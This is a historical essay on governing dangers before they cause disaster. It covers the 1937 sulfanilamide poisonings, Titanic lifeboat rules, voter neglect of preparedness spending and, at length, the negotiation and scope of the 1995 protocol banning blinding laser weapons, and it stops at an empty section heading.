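# Acting before a disaster: blinding lasers, recombinant DNA, the Year 2000 problem, and AI

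## What counts as acting before a disaster, and why is it rare?

Preemptive governance means adopting a burdensome or binding measure against a specific harm before that harm has occurred on a large scale. This is unusual, as safety law for a dangerous product or technology tends to arrive after people have died, sometimes based on a draft written years earlier. Artificial intelligence has made the exceptions more interesting, because some of the harms from it that worry people most have not happened yet. Three exceptions are the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research and the repair of computers before the year 2000. Two ordinary cases, described next, show how unusual these three are.

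### The usual order of events

In 1933 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a complete revision of the country's 1906 drug law. The first bill reached the Senate that year and began what the FDA's *Milestones US food and drug law history* calls a five-year legislative battle. The bill remained stalled even after the agency assembled an exhibit of harmful products to make its case. According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, these products were all legal under the old law and included a radium tonic that killed its users slowly and an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman.

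In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but did not test whether it was toxic, because no law required it to. The firm sent out 633 shipments, and in September and October the medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

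The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the bottles. It could legally seize them only because the label was false, since the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to seize it. Congress passed the stalled bill the following year, with an added requirement that manufacturers prove a new drug safe before selling it.

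The history of lifeboat rules is similar, but with more warnings. In 1894, Britain's Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated shipping, set minimum lifeboat capacity according to a ship's tonnage. Its top category was "10,000 and upwards", which was reasonable when the largest emigrant steamer afloat measured 12,952 tons. The *Titanic* measured 46,328. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry into her loss calculated in *Board of Trade's Administration* that the rules required boat or raft places for 962 people. Her owners had provided 1,178, and 2,201 people were on board when she hit an iceberg in April 1912. More than 800 passengers and 688 crew died, according to HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*.

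People had seen the gap. A House of Commons committee recommended in 1887 that the law should compel passenger ships to carry boats and other gear for the safety of everyone aboard, at least in moderate weather. In February 1911 the Board's own principal ship surveyor drafted a scale that would have held all 2,201. An advisory committee settled that July on a smaller increase, from about 9,600 to 14,300 cubic feet, and the Board had still not acted on it when the ship went down, as a member complained in a debate that Hansard (1912), the record of Parliament, preserves. (At the inquiry's rate of 10 cubic feet a person, even 14,300 would have left about 770 people without a place.)

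Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry why he had not changed the lifeboat table. He began with the casualty figures, saying that the Atlantic crossing was the safest mode of travel in the world and that it was wrong for a government department to regulate it "as long as the record was a clean one". He also had some decent reasons: ships were getting stronger, wireless was spreading, and more boats would crowd the decks and need extra crew. The commissioner saw much force in the explanation but held that it did not justify the delay. Under Chalmers's rule, new regulation has to wait until a disaster has happened.

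Governments moved quickly after the disaster, signing a convention on safety of life at sea in London on 20 January 1914 (IMO, *SOLAS*). It required passenger ships to carry enough lifeboats for everyone on board. But many countries suspended ratification when the First World War broke out, and the convention did not take effect in July 1915 as planned (Phillips and Sirkar 2012, *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914*).

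### Why prevention loses

Elections may help explain why acting before a disaster is rare. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward governments for preparing for natural disasters. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. For about 3,100 counties, they added up each kind of spending in the three years before each presidential election from 1988 to 2004. They then checked whether the president's party gained votes in a county when spending there rose, controlling for the county's fixed characteristics, the national swing in each election, disaster damage and the party's previous vote share.

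An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share, or roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Voters ignored preparedness spending even though it prevented far more damage than it cost. In the same data, a 1 per cent rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with about 0.105 per cent less disaster damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and preparedness spending about $670 million over two cycles, so each dollar of preparedness averted about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the value of that dollar at about $15 when they counted later cycles as well, assuming 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent annual depreciation. The federal government spent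 an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The study's standard error implies a range of very roughly $1.60 to $13 around the $7.37. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, so if it funded the best ones first, further spending would achieve less per dollar. Still, even if the $15 were five times too high, preparedness would be worth much more than it costs.

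The study offers stronger evidence on whether voters neglect preparedness than on why. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters reward projects begun and finished within one presidential term, so confusion over whom to credit is probably not the main cause. Voters did not give extra credit for very large projects either. They rewarded disaster relief paid directly to individuals, but showed no response to relief spent on collective goods. Almost all preparedness spending is on collective goods, such as a levee that protects a whole valley. Only 0.4 per cent went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward such payments for preparedness.

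A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that puts a problem on the political agenda. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, was one for California. In January of that year, experts had already called the flood defences of the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". In 2006, after a campaign that cited Katrina on the ballot itself, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64 per cent of the vote. Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little from the work, voted 67 per cent in favour.

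The effect may not last. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities, but by mid-2008 only 2 per cent called flood protection their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, so the true drop was probably smaller than it looks. Ordinary disasters seem to lack even this temporary effect, since Healy and Malhotra found that damage in a county did not significantly predict more preparedness spending there.

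Prevention is also rare because its costs come early and fall on people who know they will bear them. In October 1912, six months after the *Titanic* sank, the shipowners' spokesman in the Commons attacked draft rules that would have required lifeboat places for everyone on every passenger and emigrant ship (Hansard, 1912). He claimed to represent nine-tenths of British tonnage, and he argued that some vessels would need so much extra ballast that they could sail only at a loss. He also argued that heavy boats on the top deck would make some ships unstable, though he accepted the case for boats and rafts that together had room for everyone. He may have been partly right. But the owners had an association and a voice in Parliament, while the people the boats would save were unknown passengers on some future voyage. The owners had this advantage even after some 1,500 deaths, and before the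 sinking theirs would have been the only organized side of the argument.

The last difficulty is the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention looks unnecessary because no disaster follows. If a town raises its levee and the levee holds when the river rises, residents remember a wet spring and what the levee cost. But a year without a disaster doesn't prove that prevention worked, because the town would also have stayed dry if no flood had been coming.

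What separates the two towns is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action taken. Drug law happens to offer an unusually clear one. Ballentine credits the 1938 Act with sparing the United States a disaster like the one that thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, brought to Germany and England some 25 years later. Americans could look across the Atlantic and see, more or less, what their own country would have been like without the law. Most preventive measures have no Germany to compare with. (Congress, for its part, responded to thalidomide by finally passing another pending drug bill, in 1962.)

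Project Impact, a programme run by the federal disaster agency in the late 1990s, offers slight evidence that governments can make prevention visible if they try. It gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000 the president's party did 1.9 per cent better in the participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the counties as the cause. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

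The dangers discussed so far, such as floods, are familiar. New technology adds a problem that would remain even if voters were patient and shipowners generous. It is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar who described it in 1980. A technology is easy to control while its effects are unknown, and hard to control once they are known. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that harmful effects become evident only as people build a technology, use it on a large scale and make it part of economic life. By then many people depend on it.

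Ocean liners fit the pattern well enough. An architect could have cheaply made room for more boats while a ship was still a drawing, but hardly anyone believed that a modern ship with watertight compartments would sink. By the time the *Titanic* proved otherwise, the ships were already at sea, and their owners said some of them could not carry the extra boats. The dilemma describes a tendency and doesn't specify how much anyone can know early on or change later. Scholars have perhaps relied on it too readily. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that scholars cite Collingridge's work more than they seriously engage with it.

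### Three tests and three cases

A measure counts as preemptive governance if it passes three tests:

- The harm had not yet occurred on a large scale.
- The measure cost something or bound someone.
- The people who adopted it aimed it at that harm.

The first test includes the words "on a large scale" so that smaller accidents and early warnings don't disqualify a case. Without them almost nothing would qualify, because people seldom act on a danger that has left no trace. The 1938 drug law fails this test because a poisonous syrup had already killed more than 100 people. The surveyor's lifeboat scale of 1911 passes the tests of timing and aim but still doesn't qualify, because a draft in a ministry file binds nobody. The test of aim excludes measures that happen to help against a danger they weren't meant for. The 1938 law bound drug companies long before thalidomide, but Congress wrote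 it in response to the syrup, and nobody was thinking of birth defects from a sedative.

Three cases seem to qualify at first. In October 1995, governments banned the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. They did this by adding a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). No army had yet used such weapons widely in battle.

In 1974 a group of biologists called for a temporary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. The halt lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume.

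The Year 2000 problem came from programs that stored years as two digits and so could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Companies and governments spent heavily in the late 1990s to find, repair and test the faulty code before 2000.

All three cases are on the list because somebody acted. They are useful for learning how early action gets done, but not for learning how often people saw a danger coming and did nothing, as with the lifeboats, or acted early and achieved nothing. Choosing only successes also makes it easy to mistake a common circumstance for a cause. For instance, if respected experts backed all three efforts, that would be little evidence that their backing mattered until one knew how many failed efforts had it too.

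## How were blinding laser weapons banned before they were widely used?

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). For the next twenty years, most governments ignored the proposal or doubted that anyone would build such a weapon. The United States still opposed any treaty on the subject in January 1995, but by October it had helped to write one. Negotiators settled the wording in less than two weeks.

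### Why a weak laser can blind

A laser needs little power to destroy sight because the eye concentrates the beam. Light with a wavelength between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres, which includes visible light and the near infrared, passes through the cornea and lens, which focus it on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The rays of a laser beam are almost parallel, as if they came from a distant point, so they meet in a very small spot.

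In the dark, a pupil is roughly 7 millimetres wide. If a laser beam fills it and the eye focuses the light to a spot 0.02 millimetres wide, the spot is 350 times narrower than the pupil, so its area is 350 × 350, or 122,500, times smaller. Apart from some losses on the way, all the light that enters the pupil lands on that spot, so it is about 122,500 times as intense there as at the front of the eye. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) puts the increase at about 100,000 times or more. In daylight a pupil might be only 3 millimetres wide, and the same calculation gives 22,500 times.

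Binoculars increase the danger because they gather more light and send it into the eye. US Army safety rules extended the danger zone of one laser from 10 kilometres to 80 for anyone looking into the beam through 13-power optics.

The heat kills part of the retina, and the shock from a very short pulse can burst blood vessels and spread blood inside the eye. Doctors in 1995 had no treatment that could reverse the damage. Blinking can't protect the eye from a pulse that lasts a few billionths of a second, and an infrared beam is invisible, so it doesn't trigger a blink. Goggles block only the wavelengths they were designed for, so they may not protect against a weapon that can fire at several.

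A ban was hard to write because armies already relied on laser rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target, and on designators, which mark a target for a guided bomb. The most common rangefinder of the time worked at 1,064 nanometres, well inside the band of wavelengths dangerous to the eye, and could also blind people. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban laser weapons and keep rangefinders, but it conceded that no technical test could distinguish them. They differed only in how soldiers used them. Dazzlers, lasers meant to impair sight only temporarily, did not offer a safe middle category either. Many experts doubted that anyone could build a reliable one, because a beam that dazzles at long range will blind at short range.

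### Two decades of indifference

Sweden argued at meetings of government experts in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976 that blinding soldiers with lasers would cause unnecessary suffering, which the laws of war already forbade. The argument won little support, according to *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), a memorandum to diplomats from the campaign group Mines Action Canada. Some participants thought such weapons were a long way off.

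In 1986 Sweden tried again, with Switzerland, at an international conference of governments and Red Cross societies. Their draft resolution treated the use of lasers against people as illegal under existing law. A few states that were interested in the weapons objected. Few others joined the discussion. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that this was because most governments knew nothing of the research and thought it was science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the issue at the United Nations General Assembly that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

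Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war. After 1986 the ICRC began to watch the specialist military press, found signs that the research was real, and decided to gather evidence before asking governments for anything. It held four expert meetings:

- In June 1989, weapons experts, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers surveyed the whole subject and concluded that it was serious enough to need more study.
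- In May and June 1990, laser and eye specialists worked through the technical and medical details, including the possible means of protection.
- In November 1990, doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds, using statistics of injuries from past battles.
- In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed the law with six of the scientists. They disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding, but a large majority wanted a specific rule and thought a new protocol to the CCW was the best place for it.

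The result of the last meeting was useful because officials could support a new protocol whether or not they thought existing law already banned blinding. Sweden had argued for years that it did, which invited military lawyers to disagree.

The ICRC held the third meeting mainly because of the objection that it is better to be blinded than killed. The US Army's lawyers had argued similarly in a September 1988 memorandum that if a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy dead, a weapon that only injures the enemy's eyes can hardly count as inhumane.

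The reply was that, for most casualties, the alternative to blindness would have been a wound that healed, not death. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) gives figures showing that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and that about half of the wounded return to duty within fifty days, whereas a soldier blinded by a laser stays blind. Blindness is also an unusually severe disability, since people get some 80 to 90 per cent of their sensory information through sight and no artificial eye can restore sight.

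Armies planned to use lasers alongside bullets, not in place of them. In 1994 the US Army's lawyers wrote that troops would use lasers only at ranges where lawful weapons could also kill or more severely injure the enemy. They meant this as a defence, but it suggests that lasers would have added the risk of blindness to the existing risk of death. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) goes further and finds no credible scenario in conventional war in which a laser would save lives, because the laser's purpose was to make the enemy easier to shoot.

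The objection is stronger outside conventional war. A peacekeeper facing a crowd, or a policeman facing a hostage-taker, might use a laser instead of a rifle. But they would want a dazzler, and the experts doubted that one could be safe.

Evidence alone did not persuade governments. The ICRC took a draft resolution to the Red Cross conference due in late 1991, but the organisers suspended the conference before anyone could negotiate the resolution. In February 1993, France asked for a conference to review the CCW and tighten its rules on landmines. Most governments did not want a new subject to distract them from that work.

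Sweden pressed the other states until they gave it a way to raise blinding lasers. In December 1993, 29 states sent the UN a letter with a preparatory plan that allowed experts, once they had made progress on mines, to consider proposals on the Convention's "existing or future Protocols". Neither the letter nor the General Assembly's resolution of the same month contained the word "laser".

In August 1994 the preparatory group held one session on possible new protocols, and 12 of the 13 countries that spoke approved of a ban on blinding with lasers. By January 1995, 25 countries had declared their support. Only the United States opposed having any protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the trouble a ban would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". The review conference was likely to require consensus, so a single opponent could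 block the protocol.

### The reversal of 1995

The ICRC had meanwhile started a public campaign. In September 1994 it published a paper answering the usual objections and an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Groups including the World Medical Association and the Blinded Veterans Association joined the call for a ban. In June 1995 the European Parliament backed a ban by 247 votes to 3.

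In the spring of 1995 a Chinese state arms company, Norinco, offered a blinding laser for sale at an arms fair in the Philippines. The ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod. Norinco claimed that it could injure eyes at two to three kilometres, or at up to five if the victim was looking through a telescopic sight with sevenfold magnification. Weapons makers usually described such devices as a defence against enemy sensors, but Norinco's sales leaflet listed a major use as "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers.

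Officials who had thought blinding lasers were a distant prospect could now see one in the leaflet. Doswald-Beck credits this, along with the news that an American weapon was close to production, with ending much of the indifference. The leaflet also showed that the weapon would not remain limited to a few rich armies. American officials had reason to worry about this, because the Marine Corps had warned that enemy lasers could permanently blind troops who used binoculars.

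The American weapon was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a 19-kilogram device that fitted onto an M16 rifle. The Army said the LCMS was for finding and disrupting enemy optics. It also said the device could burn a human retina at 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). In May, Human Rights Watch published details of the LCMS and nine other American laser weapons, most of them unknown to the public and to most of Congress. The group had obtained the Army's legal review of the LCMS through a freedom of information request.

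Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had been writing to the administration since December. President Clinton answered in February that a laser protocol might draw attention away from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing, since the congressmen who wanted the laser ban were also leading the campaign against mines. On 31 July a larger group wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry. Doswald-Beck and Arkin count 51 signatories, but Human Rights Watch's appendix attributes the letter to 48.

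By then the Pentagon had begun reviewing its laser policy, and officials argued about it all summer. Its actions in the following weeks were hard to reconcile. On 31 August the Army awarded Lockheed Sanders a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS units and 25 low-power training versions. The contract was the first step in a $275 million programme to buy about 2,500 LCMS units at $85,000 to $100,000 each. (Arkin gives somewhat lower figures.) On 1 September, Perry announced that the department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban them. On 5 October his deputy cancelled the LCMS.

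Human Rights Watch suspected in September that the Pentagon had worded its policy to protect the LCMS. The policy's phrase "unenhanced vision" excludes people looking through binoculars or a gunsight, who were the people soldiers would have aimed the weapon at. The suspicion was reasonable, but the LCMS's cancellation five weeks later counts against it, or at least suggests that whoever wanted to save the programme lost. The Pentagon's spokesman said the LCMS did not fit the new policy and that Perry wanted the United States to lead by giving up such weapons.

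Why Perry changed his mind is less clear. The fullest accounts come from people who worked for the ban (Doswald-Beck at the ICRC, and Peters and Arkin with Human Rights Watch), and they might overrate the campaign's influence. But John Gresham, an Army deputy project manager with no reason to credit the campaign, gives much the same account. In *Optical warfare*, published in Military & Aerospace Electronics, he blames the public stigma of laser weapons for the end of the LCMS, which he insists was never an antipersonnel weapon.

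It also helped campaigners that few people in the Pentagon cared to defend blinding lasers. Stigma might not have been enough to stop a weapon the generals wanted. Perry found little enthusiasm for blinding among senior officers. Jan Lodal, a senior policy official, told the *Washington Post* that many people were uncomfortable with it and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

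### The text of Protocol IV

The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who chaired the laser committee, set aside four half-days for the protocol so it would not hold up the work on mines. China had not yet taken a position, but on 26 September its delegate said he was ready to negotiate. The states most concerned settled the hardest wording among themselves on 3 October, and the conference adopted the protocol by consensus on 13 October.

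Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several. The second half of that rule was added because the delegates disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The American delegation, which had taken the word from Perry's policy, thought it covered weapons that had other functions besides blinding. The French took it to mean "exclusively", which would have made a weapon legal if it had almost any second function. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American reading into the article.

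The ban covers only weapons that blind "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The United States wanted this limit so it could keep lasers that attack optical equipment.

Article 2 covers an army's other lasers. The January draft would have banned using a laser beam to blind people "as a method of warfare". Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might be charged with a war crime. Britain added that it would have to restrict its use of lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. The German delegation replied that governments should worry more about soldiers losing their sight than about soldiers facing prosecution. The draft already had an exception for accidents, and criminal courts routinely judge intent.

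Germany then proposed to forbid only orders to blind. China objected that this would exempt a soldier who blinded an enemy on his own initiative. In the end the delegates moved the duty from the soldier to the state. Under Article 2, governments must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid causing permanent blindness when they use lasers, including training their troops. Some delegates said informally that precautions could also mean buying rangefinders that do not harm the eye.

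This compromise left a gap, because no article plainly forbids a soldier from deliberately aiming an ordinary rangefinder at an enemy's eyes. Governments must train their soldiers not to do this, and Doswald-Beck argues that a commander could not lawfully order it. Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared that they understood the protocol to prohibit all deliberate blinding, but the American delegation objected even to those statements.

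Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use of lasers. The January draft had a similar clause. On the evening of 3 October, negotiators in an informal session added that legitimate use includes aiming lasers at optical equipment, apparently to win over states that had doubts about Article 2.

Supporters of the ban disagreed about how much the exception in Article 3 allows. Doswald-Beck argues that when a laser hits a camera that feeds a screen, it damages the camera, and any injury to a person nearby is accidental. When it hits a pair of binoculars, it passes through the glass without damaging it and blinds the person using them. On her reading, that injury is not incidental, so Article 3 does not excuse it. Arkin reads the text as forbidding only lasers used against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck's reading fits the purpose of the protocol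 better, but Arkin's seems closer to the words of Article 1. However one reads the exception, that article does not cover a weapon designed to blind only people who are looking through binoculars or similar optics.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to visual acuity below 20/200 with both eyes. A person at 20/200 sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200 feet. The United States had proposed a threshold of 20/400, which would have excluded more injuries.

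John Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, advised against defining blindness by a number for visual acuity. Acuity measures how blurred a person's sight is, which suits cataracts, but a laser destroys patches of the retina and may leave holes in the field of view. He suggested a plain description of the disability instead. Several delegations insisted on a number to tell whether someone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The article therefore contains both. Because the test uses both eyes together, a soldier who loses sight in only one eye would probably not count as blind.

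### Transfer, production and verification

Article 1 also forbids governments to transfer the weapons to anyone, including armed groups. Austria proposed this, pointing out that a country could otherwise obey the protocol and still sell the lasers to a country that had not joined. Several delegations were reluctant to open another subject while they were struggling with the rules on use. Most of the others insisted on it, the reluctant ones asked their governments for new instructions, and the clause was in the text by 5 October. According to Peters, no earlier treaty had banned both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon.

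A proposal to ban production failed. Ten states supported it, but four spoke against it, arguing that a ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate that. Hoffmann agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. Illegal production is harder to detect than an illegal sale because it can stay inside one factory, while a sale involves a buyer and often advertising, as Norinco had shown.

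The protocol has no way to verify compliance with its rules on use or transfer. Austria proposed a mild article under which governments would consult each other about compliance problems, and India strongly supported it. Delegates dropped it mainly for lack of time. Even with more time, verification would have been technically difficult because a blinding weapon and a rangefinder can have the same wavelength and similar power. An inspector could not have told them apart by measuring their light, and would have had to examine design documents, training manuals and orders.

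The negotiators also ran out of time to settle which wars the protocol would cover. They had agreed that it should cover civil wars as well as wars between states, but they planned to copy the wording from the new landmine rules, and the talks on those rules broke down. The committee's report records the agreement, but the protocol doesn't include it.

The protocol needed the consent of twenty states to enter into force, which it did on 30 July 1998. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) notes that the US Senate had still not ratified it, although President Clinton had promised the United States would abide by its terms.

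### Does the ban pass the three tests?

The aim is clear. Governments wrote the protocol against permanent blinding by lasers, and its title names the weapon.

The protocol also bound the states that joined, though less strictly than its supporters had hoped. The LCMS was the most visible weapon to be abandoned, but the Pentagon gave it up under its own policy. The protocol might have allowed it, since the Army had always described its target as optics. Within weeks an Army lawyer argued that the protocol allowed soldiers to blind individual enemies, a reading that Perry later rejected.

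Lasers had already hurt people before blinding laser weapons were banned. One study counted 180 accidental laser eye injuries in the United States between 1964 and 1994, among technicians, patients, pilots and others. A 19-year-old German civilian suffered bleeding in his retina while watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away. A ban on weapons would not have prevented these accidents.

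Some cases looked more like attacks. Four laser incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft were reported in late 1989, months after the two countries had agreed to avoid harmful uses of lasers in peacetime. One of them damaged a crew member's sight. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier measuring the distance to an Iraqi bunker saw a red flash from it and lost the vision in his left eye. US military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, possibly because troops had used rangefinders to blind people on purpose. It cited numerous reports but gave no count of the injured.

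Militaries had also deployed laser weapons. British warships carried a laser dazzler in the early 1980s, and the Royal Navy reportedly used it against pilots in the Falklands War. The US Army sent two prototypes of Stingray, a laser for armoured vehicles, to the Gulf but did not use them.

Peters writes that the protocol banned blinding lasers before they were widely deployed. After at least twenty years of research in several countries, and some $400 million of American spending by one estimate, no army was known to have put them into full production or issued them in significant numbers. Doswald-Beck goes further and calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used on the battlefield. That may be slightly too strong, given the suspicions that such lasers were used in the Iran–Iraq war.

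## Has the laser ban held, and did it give up anything armies wanted?

The ban seems to have held for at least its first twenty years. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, wrote that no state had violated the protocol after joining it, and that none had ever used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. Crootof, an American law professor, was arguing that the ban is a poor model for autonomous weapons, so she had little reason to exaggerate its success. But she gave no evidence for the claim, and it can't cover the years after 2015.

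The protocol has 111 parties, according to the United Nations' official register, *Protocole additionnel à la Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation de l'emploi*. Trinidad and Tobago was the latest to join, in July 2024. The United States joined in January 2009, more than thirteen years after its diplomats helped to write the text. The parties also include the six other countries that Human Rights Watch named in 1995 as having allegedly researched blinding lasers: Britain, China, France, Germany, Israel and Russia.

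Membership in the ban is lower among the countries that worried the Pentagon. The Pentagon's electronic warfare plan for 1996, which Peters quotes, listed Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria as countries believed to have a "genuine interest" in turning commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. Of the five, only Iraq has joined, in 2014.

The ban's clean record is also less reassuring because nobody inspects for compliance. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the protocol doesn't forbid governments to develop or stockpile blinding lasers, or require them to disclose what they hold. Widespread use would be harder to hide, because it would leave many soldiers with similar retinal burns. In the 1991 Gulf War, at least two American service members suffered laser injuries in separate incidents, and both cases reached the medical literature. The lack of reported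 victims is therefore decent evidence against large-scale use, but weak evidence against hidden stocks or occasional use.

The Federation's chronology conflicts with Crootof's statement that no state had ever used such lasers in war. It includes a claim that Soviet-built lasers blinded Chinese soldiers during the war between China and Vietnam in the 1970s, and it lists over 4,000 Iranian soldiers as injured by Iraqi lasers in the 1980s. Neither would have breached the ban, which came later. But if 4,000 soldiers were injured, it would be hard to argue that governments acted before large-scale harm. The Federation gives no source for the number, and doesn't say how many of the injured lost their sight or whether the lasers were built to blind. The figure is too poorly supported to rule out the laser ban as an example of acting before a disaster, but it is a reason for caution.

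### Why a laser in the eyes is usually not a violation

Reports of laser attacks can be hard to confirm, as an incident from 1987 shows. American authorities said that a laser was involved in an encounter between a Soviet ship and two US military aircraft, and the Defense Intelligence Agency claimed that the laser had impaired a co-pilot for ten minutes. Two specialists on lasers and the eye doubted the account. They argued that a flash can blind someone briefly without injury only if the eye has adapted to the dark, and that nobody else in the crew had been affected or had reported a bright light.

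Suppose the American account was right in every detail, and that the same thing happened today. It would still probably not violate the protocol. Article 1 applies to weapons designed to blind permanently, and a co-pilot who recovers in ten minutes gives no sign of what the designers intended. The laser might have been a rangefinder, a dazzler or a device for jamming optical sensors. (The injury is only evidence, though. A weapon built to blind permanently remains illegal even if it merely dazzles someone who is far enough away.)

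The encounter also took place in peacetime, while the Convention was written for armed conflict. Thirteen parties, including Germany, Canada and Australia, have declared that the protocol should apply in peacetime or in all circumstances, and Britain has declared something similar. The Dutch government's treaty database has their statements in English (Overheid.nl, *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use*). China and Russia have not made such a declaration. The American delegate promised in May 1996 that his country would refrain from using the banned weapons "at all times", but the United States did not repeat this in the formal statement it filed on joining.

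These declarations commit only the governments that make them. Germany's covers how German forces use their own lasers, but it doesn't protect a German pilot from a laser on a foreign ship whose government has promised nothing about peacetime. If a coast guard vessel shines a laser at a foreign crew during a dispute over a reef, and the sailors see spots for a few minutes, the act may be dangerous and may break other rules, but Protocol IV barely covers it.

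Dazzlers are the largest category of lasers that the ban does not prohibit. Crootof notes that American forces used them in Iraq. The harm they do depends on distance. Once a beam has spread well beyond its original width, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a dazzler set for a driver 1,000 metres away delivers about 100 times as much light per square centimetre to someone at 100 metres. Doswald-Beck observed that military journals of the early 1990s increasingly mentioned only the dazzling effects of such lasers. She estimated that the battlefield lasers then under development, which were also meant to attack sensors, could permanently blind the naked eye at several hundred metres or even a kilometre.

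The law handles this mostly through Article 2, which requires feasible precautions and training. A soldier who misjudges the range and blinds someone with a lawful dazzler has probably not broken the ban, and neither has his government if it trained him properly. Lasers could therefore still blind people even if everyone obeyed the ban.

### The Army lawyer's reading

The first known challenge to the ban came from within the US Army, nineteen days after the conference adopted it. On 1 November 1995 W. Hays Parks, the Army's specialist on the law of war, wrote a memorandum on what the protocol meant for Army programmes. He concluded that the states in Vienna had sought to prohibit only mass blinding. In his view, they had not decided that blinding an individual enemy soldier with a laser was illegal or caused unnecessary suffering. The memorandum went out as a "preliminary analysis", but it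 was signed on behalf of the Judge Advocate General, the Army's chief lawyer.

Parks was right that the protocol doesn't state that blinding causes unnecessary suffering, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Article 1 prohibits a type of weapon and sets no minimum number of victims. A rifle-mounted laser blinds people one at a time, so on his reading the ban would not have covered the kind of weapon that had caused the alarm.

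In April 1996 Senator Leahy and Representative Evans, who had campaigned for the ban, wrote to Defense Secretary Perry to complain that the exception for individuals had no basis in the text or the negotiations, would make the protocol "meaningless", and would encourage other countries to read the rules just as loosely. Perry replied on 8 May. According to Peters, he stated unequivocally that both the Convention and Pentagon policy forbade targeting an individual combatant with a laser designed to blind permanently. He acknowledged that the protocol still allowed research and production, but said the department had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using".

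A defence secretary's letter sets policy, which a successor could have changed. The statement the United States filed in 2009 is better evidence that Parks's reading was abandoned. The United States could have used it to record a right to blind individual soldiers, but the statement deals only with Article 2 and says that commanders should be judged on the information they reasonably had at the time.

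### Did the treaty stop anything?

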